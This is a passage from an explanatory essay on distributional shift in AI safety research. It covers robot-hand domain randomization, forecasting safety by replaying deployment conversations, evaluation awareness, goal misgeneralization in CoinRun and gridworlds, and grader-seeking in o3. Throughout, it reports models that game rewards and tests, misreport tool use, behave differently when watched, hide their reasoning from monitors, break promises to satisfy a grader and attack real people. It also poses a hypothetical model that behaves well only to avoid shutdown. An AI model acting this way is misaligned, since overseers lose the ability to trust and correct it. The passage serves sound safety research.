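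In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI automated that choice. Each property $\lambda_i$ of the simulator, such as the size of the cube or the friction of the fingers, has a range, and each training run draws a value from it at random:

$$\lambda_i \sim \text{Uniform}(\phi_i^{L},\,\phi_i^{H})$$

Automatic domain randomization then adjusts the ends of the range:

1. At the start, $\phi_i^{L}=\phi_i^{H}$ for every property, so there is only one simulated world.
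2. In some runs, the software fixes one property at an end of its range, draws the others as usual, and records how well the hand does.
3. After enough runs at that end, the software averages the scores. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves the end outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the end inwards.
4. Training continues in the new range, and the software repeats the check for every end of every range.

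The simulated worlds therefore become more varied only as fast as the system controlling the hand learns to handle them. OpenAI ran the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice this way, all of it in simulation.

The hand's controller also had a memory that kept information from moment to moment while its weights stayed fixed. When researchers wiped this memory partway through a simulated run, the hand slowed down and then recovered its speed. This is good evidence that the controller had been identifying which world it was in and adjusting to it. There were too many worlds to memorise a response for each, so learning to adjust worked better.

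The researchers put a rubber glove on the real robot's hand, tied two of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still managed most of its moves, though it did not perform at its best. These tests were demonstrations more than measurements, but they are the most persuasive part of the work because none of these disturbances had occurred in training.

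The hand finished only 60% of attempts that needed 15 face rotations and 20% of those with the hardest scramble, which needs 26. It made ten attempts at each, so its true success rate on the hardest scramble could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and the network learned only how to move the fingers. In the main results, sensors inside the cube measured the positions of its faces. The method also widened the ranges of only those properties that engineers had thought to include.

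OpenAI disbanded its robotics team in 2021. By then it had an easier source of variety for its language models, the public internet. GPT-3 (2020) trained on a large part of it, which covered an enormous range of subjects and styles without anyone having to list them. The model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, much as the robot hand had likewise adjusted to a new world. Developers have since returned to simulated worlds, using coding tasks and mock workplaces to train agents by reinforcement learning.

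Broad data made many old examples of shift less troubling, since a model that has read about almost everything seldom meets a wholly new topic. But it also made it hard to tell where the training distribution ends. Cobbe could say exactly which levels an agent had seen, but nobody can say for every kind of request whether a language model has seen it, and much of OpenAI's recent work on shift is about testing.

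### Replaying real conversations

Safety tests for language models have mostly used prompts that people wrote, generated or selected because they were likely to cause failures. These prompts can show whether a model can fail badly, but they are a poor guide to how often it will fail in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, developers need a sample from the deployment distribution, but a new model has no deployment conversations to sample before its release.

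In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues test a candidate model on conversations that users had with the previous model. They take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The candidate model writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another language model grades the replies to count the known kinds. The researchers then freeze the grading procedure, record the rates as a forecast, and run the same procedure on real traffic after release to check the forecast.

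The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about having used a tool. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

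The simulation predicted the direction of change better than "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. Overall, the simulation did about as well as a forecast that assumed GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. It was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. It was also more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers care most about these categories, but they can't know in advance which ones they will be.

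The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The behaviour had first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a retrospective audit of simulated conversations found it there, so the method could have revealed the problem before that model's release.

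Williams and colleagues traced their errors by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations. If $r(X\to Y)$ is the rate at which model $X$ misbehaves when it continues conversations from model $Y$'s deployment, and $r(X)$ is its real rate, then

$$\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X)}=\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X\to X)}\times\frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X)}$$

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using the old model's conversations, which is distributional shift in the inputs. The second measures the effect of an artificial testing environment, for example one in which tools respond differently. Most of the largest errors came from the testing environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

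That is encouraging, since developers can fix an environment more easily than predict what users will ask next. The researchers say they have since corrected a difference between their testing software and the software that serves users. Agents are harder to test, because they read files and send requests whose results depend on the current state of the world. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. The team therefore had a second language model imitate the tools, with access to the original transcript, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only network services. When a third model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Without these aids, it chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

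The method is also limited to replaying one turn, so it does not show how users react to a new model over weeks, or what happens when those reactions feed back into training, as they did in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### When a model can tell a test from real use

Replaying real conversations also helps with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model judge whether each transcript was a test. They also checked how often the model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended), and how often it discussed how it might be graded or overseen.

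| Source of the transcript | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

The first column resembles the result from the chest X-ray study, in which a network could identify the hospital almost every time. Here the clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or act differently if it does. But if it does act differently, its behavior will shift between testing and use in a way that the test cannot measure.

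For example, suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of the cases it classifies as tests and 30% of the cases it classifies as real. It classifies 99% of tests correctly, but it also classifies 5% of real cases as tests. It then breaks the rule in 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 30% = 5.25% of tests and 0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 30% = 28.75% of real cases. Importance weighting could correct the measured rate in principle, if developers knew which test cases the model had classified as real. But each of those cases would need a weight of 95, so a thousand test cases would give about as precise an estimate as 11 real cases.

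There is good evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its results, but less agreement about how. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13.0% to 0.4%. The share of cases in which the model said it was being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and the researchers thought that greater awareness probably explained part of the improvement.

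*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for models that most often guessed wrongly what a test was about. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one moved its score substantially in opposite directions.

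An experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, stating that the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The two findings may be compatible, because the added line identified the task as a test and also hinted at what it measured. Peralice calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with accidental loopholes, which suggests that low cheating rates on obvious traps may not carry over to other work.

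Developers' own reports leave the size of the effect unclear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic got this figure by examining the model's internal activity as well as its words. Cheema objects that the company did not say whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems fair, since the score can't be corrected using only the share of affected transcripts.

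The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, published the blog post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on December 2. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether someone was monitoring them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published the next day, discusses evaluation awareness and external validity, which is whether test results hold outside the test. OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and audits that try to make a model misbehave.

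A model can also make the opposite mistake and take real use for a test. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The investigators therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought nothing was real. Such behaviour is still relevant to real use if the model could make the same mistake there.

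Replayed conversations remove most of the clues, but OpenAI still has to judge what the model did, and that is getting harder too. OpenAI's graders detect some kinds of deception by reading the model's written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the AISI report behind the blog post, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. It also reports that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though AISI has no figures for how often they do so in normal use.

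### Can training be broad enough?

The best argument for breadth is that new situations usually combine familiar elements. A robot hand that has coped with thousands of combinations of friction, weight and size has a reasonable chance of coping when it wears a rubber glove. Users' requests also change slowly. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that researchers can use without access to OpenAI's records. Even with this older data, the forecasts for most categories of misbehaviour were within a factor of three of the real rate on average. If misbehaviour depended heavily on the details of current conversations, data this old should have been nearly useless.

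However, no training set can cover a world that keeps changing, partly because people change it in response to new models. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent conversations. They were right about which of two models behaved better only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rates of misbehaviour also varied within a single model's deployment, often by more than they changed between one model and the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the model's instructions may explain some of that. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show what happens when a model gains a substantially new ability. People will ask that model for things nobody asked its predecessor, so the old conversations will not include those requests.

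Tests on real conversations can miss rare disasters even if the distribution of conversations doesn't change. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Developers can sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. This is importance weighting again, so it works only if the data already contains conversations of the risky kind.

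Training on more varied situations therefore seems worthwhile, and the evidence from CoinRun to ChatGPT is that it makes most failures less common. That is weaker evidence of safety, because the remaining failures are concentrated in situations that nobody sampled, and more varied training does not by itself make a model recognize those situations. In its 2016 announcement, OpenAI asked for systems that would at least fail gracefully, but neither the CoinRun agents nor the robot hand could stop and ask for help.

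## DeepMind: agents that stay skilled but pursue the wrong goal

An agent in an unfamiliar situation may not know what to do, or it may remain skilful but pursue a goal its designers never wanted. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have found clear examples of both failures, mostly in small simulated worlds. Loss of skill is usually less dangerous, because a confused agent mainly causes accidents, while a competent one can do a lot of work towards the wrong goal.

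### The lava test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds, each for one safety problem. A gridworld is a board on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The boards in this paper are at most 10 by 10 cells. In the world for distributional shift, the agent has to use a bridge to get past a lake of lava and reach a goal. It loses a point for every step, gains 50 for reaching the goal, and can take at most 100 steps.

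The bridge stays in the same place throughout training, but in the test it is one cell further up or down. Leike and colleagues trained the agent on only one lava world because the test world would not have been new to an agent that had practised on many. An agent could still pass by looking where the lava is and steering around it, or by learning a route that stays as far from the lava as possible, so that a small change does no harm.

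The team trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. They ran each one 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. In the test world, Rainbow scored −72.5 on average and A2C −78.5. An agent that bumped into a wall for all 100 steps would have scored −100, and one that walked directly to the goal would have finished well above zero. Some agents bumped into the same wall until time ran out, and others ran straight at the lava.

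These agents had learned moves that worked on one board and had no alternative when the board changed. They had no recognisable wrong goal. Leike and colleagues called this a robustness problem, meaning that the agent's reward is exactly what its designers want but something makes it hard to earn. They thought such problems less urgent than faulty rewards. An agent that becomes more robust earns more reward, so training encourages robustness, whereas a faulty reward gives an agent no reason to correct the fault. That argument assumes that the agent's mistakes reduce its reward during training, which is not always true.

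### Moving the coin

In OpenAI's CoinRun, the coin always lies at the far right of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), a mostly university team with one member at DeepMind, studied what agents learn from this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place the agent could reach.

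The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Its score made this harder to see. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The baseline agent presumably picked it up so often because the coin lay in its path, and the standard agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at staying alive. Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind tested the agent's goal more directly in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). When they made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

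Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent pursue it far more reliably, and doing so in a larger share of levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find it anywhere in new levels.

Langosco and colleagues found other habits harder to break. They trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it still went to that corner after they moved the cheese. Varying the cheese's position around the corner during training did not stop the agent from relying on location until the region was quite large.

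It was also unclear whether the CoinRun agent's goal was to move right or to reach the wall at the end of every level. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right". But the agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that predicted future reward. The critic's predictions were highest at the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The actor and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained together on the same correct reward.

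### What counts as a wrong goal

It is easy to read too much into the word "goal", so Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour alone. They call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief fine-tuning, gets it to do the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if, without any tuning, what it does amounts to performing that task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting:

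- the model is capable of what its designers intended;
- its behaviour is not consistent with that intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

An agent can fit this description even if its network does not represent a goal or want anything. The lava agents do not fit it, because they did no other task well.

Langosco and colleagues use a statistical definition. They compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent took: that it was pursuing some reward $R$, or that it was following some fixed rule $d$ with no aim. The agent counts as goal-directed if

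$$\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\;>\;\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

where $\eta$ is how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization is then goal-directed behaviour that earns little of the intended reward. On a small grid, a simulated agent that walked straight to where the goal used to be came out as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999, and one that wandered at random scored 0.0674. For larger systems the calculation is impractical, as it needs a list of every goal the agent might have.

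The behavioural definition is easier to apply but very broad. Shah and colleagues suggest it could even cover the pneumonia network that learned to recognise hospitals, with "detect the hospital" as the network's goal. Two of their other examples are more informative.

One example concerns an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it was not given. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this one too, despite repeated penalties, and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. It could have detected the mistake, because its inputs included its past rewards. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, it merely got stuck. The agent came from another project and was not designed to fail. People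 discovered the failure when they tested it.

The other example involves continual learning. An agent on a 10 by 10 grid earns a point for each tree it chops. It never stops learning, and nobody resets its world. The grid holds up to ten trees, and when $n$ are standing, the chance that a new one appears is

$$r(n)=\max\left(10^{-6},\;0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

The chance of a new tree growing is about 22% with five trees, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. At first the agent chops so badly that getting faster always increases its reward, so it would improve in the same way whether its goal were to chop sustainably or as fast as possible. As the agent gets better, trees become scarce, and it keeps chopping until most copies of its world are bare. It learns to leave a few trees standing only after a long period of almost no reward.

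Here the agent caused the distributional shift itself by becoming competent. Continual learning eventually corrected the mistake, but only because the trees could grow back. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest never recovered.

### Why a correct reward does not prevent it

Shah and colleagues also give a toy example without a neural network. An assistant learns to book flights by finding a scoring rule that reproduces Alice's past choices. Alice's own rule subtracts 1 for each unit of cost, 5 for each stop and 3 for a night flight. The assistant learns a rule that *adds* 1 for each unit of cost, subtracts 5 for each stop and *adds* 2 for a night flight. The first three flights below are one of the lists it learned from. The last two are a new choice, added here for illustration.

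| Flight | Cost | Stops | At night | Score by Alice's rule | Score by the assistant's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choice, A | 7 | 0 | Yes | **−10** | **9** |
| Past choice, B | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice, C | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| New choice, D | 3 | 0 | No | **−3** | 3 |
| New choice, E | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | **11** |

The assistant picks flight A under both rules, so it makes no mistakes on the old data. Given the new choice, it books the expensive night flight. All the feedback was correct, but it did not contain enough information to tell the rules apart.

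The same thing happens in reinforcement learning. Let $R$ be the intended reward and $R'$ a substitute, such as a reward for reaching the end of the level. If $R(\tau)=R'(\tau)$ for every path $\tau$ that occurs in training, then training on $R$ makes the same changes to the weights as training on $R'$. Which goal the agent learns depends on other things, such as its random starting weights and which pattern is simpler for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to often learn the substitute goal, because substitutes tend to be simpler or to come up more frequently than the intended goal.

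This also suggests why a few random coins help so much. Suppose an end-seeking agent and a coin-seeking agent both complete every level, and the end-seeker accidentally hits a randomly placed coin 55% of the time. If 2% of levels have random coins, the coin-seeker averages 10 points a level and the end-seeker averages 10 − 0.02 × 0.45 × 10 = 9.91. A developer comparing training scores could easily miss a gap of less than 1%, but even a small difference can shape what the agent learns if it is consistent, as it is across 2,000 levels.

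However, more data of the same kind would not help, because anything that never varies in training can become part of the goal. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned Alice's habit of meeting friends in restaurants before the COVID-19 pandemic. During the pandemic, it might keep booking restaurants and even argue with Alice about it, despite knowing that she would prefer a video call.

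### What a robust agent must know

If agents fail because they confuse the coin with the wall beside it, a robust agent presumably has to know which of them brings the reward. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. A causal model describes which things cause which others, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict what will happen if somebody changes one of them. Richens and Everitt showed that any agent that does nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximately correct causal model of whatever affects its reward, however it was built or trained. The lower the agent's regret, meaning the reward it loses compared with the best possible choices, the more accurate the model must be.

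The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. As some change to the world becomes more likely, a different action becomes best at some point. That point depends on the probabilities in the causal model, so an agent that switches actions at the right point for every such change must in effect have those probabilities.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The set of shifts includes changes to each relevant part of the world, separately and in combination.
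- The agent gets enough information about each shift to adapt to it.
- No single action is best whatever the world is like.
- The agent's decision affects its reward but not the other variables that the reward depends on.

The last assumption suits a diagnosis better than a game, where each move changes what comes next. *General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the idea to agents that can achieve many goals over several steps, and proposes extracting their world models to find faults in their behaviour. It makes an exception for agents that only ever consider the immediate outcome, because they can act perfectly without learning how their actions change the world.

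The theorem is reassuring about agents' knowledge but establishes little about their goals. It does not show that training will produce a robust agent, or that an agent with a good causal model will use it as intended. Richens and Everitt point out that the same model could serve any objective. For example, an agent could understand that coins bring reward and still run to the wall.

### DeepMind's plan and its weak point

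DeepMind set out its response in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The plan proposes two defences against misaligned models. The first is to build a better model through robust training and amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone. The second is to limit the damage if that fails, by monitoring the model and restricting what it can access. Robust training most directly targets misgeneralization. Developers look for situations in which the model would go wrong, as the agent did in CoinRun, and add them to its training. The plan also relies on interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, and on estimates of the model's uncertainty.

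Shah and colleagues had already discussed most of these ideas in 2022, along with their drawbacks. Varied training works if developers can guess in advance what will vary. A system could instead track every goal that fits its training data and defer to a person when those goals conflict, but it may hardly ever act if it requires all of them to support the same action. Interpretability tools could reveal a bad goal behind good behaviour, but training against what they reveal might produce a model whose bad goals they can't detect.

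Their hardest case is a model that has an unintended goal and has learned that its developers will shut it down if it misbehaves. It acts exactly as intended throughout training, so no reward based on its outputs can distinguish it from a model with the right goal, however varied the training is. This was a thought experiment in 2022, but experiments since then, mostly outside DeepMind, have found a milder version of the problem in language models.

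### Language models that follow the grader

Language models can misgeneralize without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave DeepMind's Gopher model ten examples in which it had to ask a user for the values of two unknown variables before working out a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it often began by asking what 6 was. It had learned to ask at least one question, which had been right in every example.

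In reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from a grader, a program that scores the model's work. More troublingly, the model could learn to seek high scores instead of trying to do what the developers want. Both goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, just as heading for the end wall and going for the coin can look the same in CoinRun. *AI Safety Gridworlds* contained a simple relative of this problem, in which the agent lost 30 points for taking a forbidden short cut, but only when a supervisor was present. Both algorithms learned to take the short cut when the supervisor was away.

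Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to move the coin. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of false documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If $r_1$ is how often a model uses a style when the grader supposedly likes it and users do not, and $r_2$ is how often it does so when the preferences are reversed, then the measure of reward-seeking is

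$$\Delta=\log\frac{r_1}{1-r_1}-\log\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The documents had to put the two parties in conflict because, in early trials, models that read about only one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it. Nobody could then tell whom the models were trying to please.

The researchers applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and a fictional EU law, the results changed comparatively little.

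They also tested the model's honesty. It had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set described the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
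|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

The late model was therefore honest mainly when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. Before it had read any of the documents, it already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the documents made it honest in one condition and changed its behavior little in the other. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

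Reward hacking seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks where the models could cheat by editing the tests. The trained version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The trained version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

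The o3 results may not generalise far, because they come from one training run, the tasks were mostly short, and none of these models was the o3 that the public used. The method is also imperfect. Højmark and colleagues checked it on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right one, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already did. Fine-tuning on false documents could also change a model in unintended ways.

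Even so, the results show that the remedy that worked in CoinRun is hard to apply here. Developers could scatter coins around the level, but they cannot easily create training situations in which satisfying the grader goes unrewarded, because the grader determines the reward. They can make the grader more accurate, so that it rewards unintended behaviour less often, but a model that correctly predicts an accurate grader will still receive the maximum reward.

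The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training could even make things worse by making reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant however unlikely it is at the start, and the amount of variety needed follows an approximate power law in that starting probability.

A simple count shows why this might happen. Suppose a model makes 10,000 practice attempts, divided evenly among ten environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be rewarded in at most 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, that falls to ten. In both cases, working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000 attempts.

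But doing what the user wants also works in every environment, so variety alone should not favour satisfying the grader over satisfying the user. On this account, training favours the grader when it includes any task in which the grader rewards something the user did not want. This fits the results for the models that had learned to cheat, and suggests that developers should put as much effort into removing exploitable tasks as into adding new ones.

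Testing such arguments requires measurements from real training. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They note that most discussion of how traits spread is still qualitative, and they offer the measurements as a shared basis for comparing the competing arguments.

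### Do skills generalize further than goals?

Some researchers expect that an AI system's skills will generally carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. If they are right, more capable systems would be more dangerous under distributional shift.

The best argument for this is that experience corrects an agent's mistakes about facts but not its mistakes about goals. Lava destroys an agent whatever its goal, so any agent that keeps learning has reason to learn about lava. Leike and colleagues made this point when they described robustness as something agents have an incentive to acquire. After training, nothing similar corrects an agent that runs past the coin, because it is doing well by the standard of its own goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, add that understanding the world better can make matters worse,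 because an agent with the wrong goal will then plan for it more competently. The causal-model theorem fits this view, since an agent can use the same good model of the world to pursue any goal.

On the other hand, goals may be easier to teach than skills. CoinRun agents needed 16,000 levels before they could solve nearly 90% of new ones, while 2,000 levels with a randomly placed coin were enough to redirect an agent's skills. The comparison is rough, because that agent also learned from 98,000 ordinary levels. Language models have a further advantage because their training text describes at length what people want and object to, and recognising a bad outcome is often easier than bringing about a good one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the evidence for the pessimistic view still fairly speculative, since the demonstrations used test conditions very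 unlike training and did not show that the same thing happens in realistic settings. It added that developers are unlikely to deploy a system whose skills fail along with its goals.

What carried over to new environments depended on what had varied in training, so the experiments don't support a general law about whether skills or goals carry over. The lava agents lost their skills, while the first CoinRun agents kept theirs but missed the coin. CoinRun's designers had varied the level layout in thousands of ways but always put the coin in the same position, so agents learned to handle any layout but learned nothing specific about coins. When researchers also varied the coin's position, the goal carried over too.

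The pessimists' case is therefore strongest where developers cannot vary the feature that matters. Every episode of reinforcement learning has a grader, much as every level had a wall at its end, and the o3 results suggest that models can come to depend on the grader. Those results come from a real training run at a leading company, which partly addresses the complaint about unrealistic settings, though the researchers implanted artificial beliefs. Measuring how often such constant features mislead models would be more useful than either argument. Shah and colleagues asked for this in 2022, along with a study of whether the problem grows or shrinks as models get larger.

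## Berkeley: agents that recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help

If training leaves open whether an agent should go for the coin or the wall, the agent could stop and ask somebody. Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, has built a research programme on this idea. He argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that distributional shift is inevitable, so agents should learn to detect it and act cautiously when they do.

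The programme addresses problems from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a well-known roadmap by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Its four parts cover robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider systems around a model. The monitoring part includes detecting anomalous inputs and making models' stated confidence reliable. Plaut works on both, and on what an agent should do after it notices something unfamiliar.

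### The coffee robot and the vase

Plaut begins by arguing that developers would presumably not release a system that misbehaved in training, so misbehaviour in use is probably due to some difference between training and use. Plaut allows for exceptions, such as faults too rare to show up in tests, faults that developers knew about and accepted, and harm from several agents that are each safe alone. The original Epic sepsis model is probably a partial exception, since much of its trouble came from how its developers defined sepsis.

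Plaut thinks that broader training helps but can never cover everything, and that developers can't rely on an agent to generalize correctly to whatever they left out. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a worktop holding only mugs and ingredients, but in use finds a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be bad, good or unimportant, and the training data fit all three. Even a more intelligent robot couldn't work out which is true, because the data don't contain that information.

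The same kind of ambiguity can lead to goal misgeneralization, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that many training methods are vulnerable to it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attempts to predict which goal an agent will adopt, using agents from over 100 training pipelines. Developers may learn to make such predictions, but these would not give the robot any information about the vase's value.

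Constant supervision would help an agent in unfamiliar situations, but there are too few people to check every action, and they are often too slow. An AI supervisor can fail under the same distributional shift. Plaut therefore wants the agent to ask for help when it needs it, and to do nothing or follow a safe fallback until help arrives. This requires the agent to find the problem, whereas most work on oversight, including the amplified oversight in DeepMind's plan, leaves that to the overseer.

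### Would a misaligned agent ask?

Plaut proposes training agents to be uncertain about their own objective, which gives them a reason to ask for help. An agent with the wrong goal might prefer not to draw attention to it. Plaut accepts that such an agent would probably misreport its uncertainty, and does not propose asking for help as a way to catch misaligned systems after release.

Some invented numbers show how the incentive works. Suppose pushing past the vase gains the coffee robot 1 point if the vase is unimportant and loses it 20 if the vase matters. Giving up scores 0, and asking costs 0.1. If the robot thinks the vase matters with probability $p$, then its expected scores are

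$$\text{push past: }(1-p)-20p\qquad\qquad\text{ask: }(1-p)-0.1$$

because a robot that asks will push past only if it hears that it may. Asking beats pushing past whenever $p$ is above 0.5%, and it beats giving up as long as $p$ is below 90%. But a robot that is certain the vase doesn't matter will never ask, however wrong it is.

So the answer to the objection works only if training leaves the agent uncertain when it should be. It does little to address the hardest case in the DeepMind work, a model that has learned an unintended goal and behaves well to avoid being shut down. Plaut describes that case as distributional shift too, from supervised to unsupervised situations. That seems right, but such a model would detect the shift and have no reason to report it.

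### Asking for help in CoinRun

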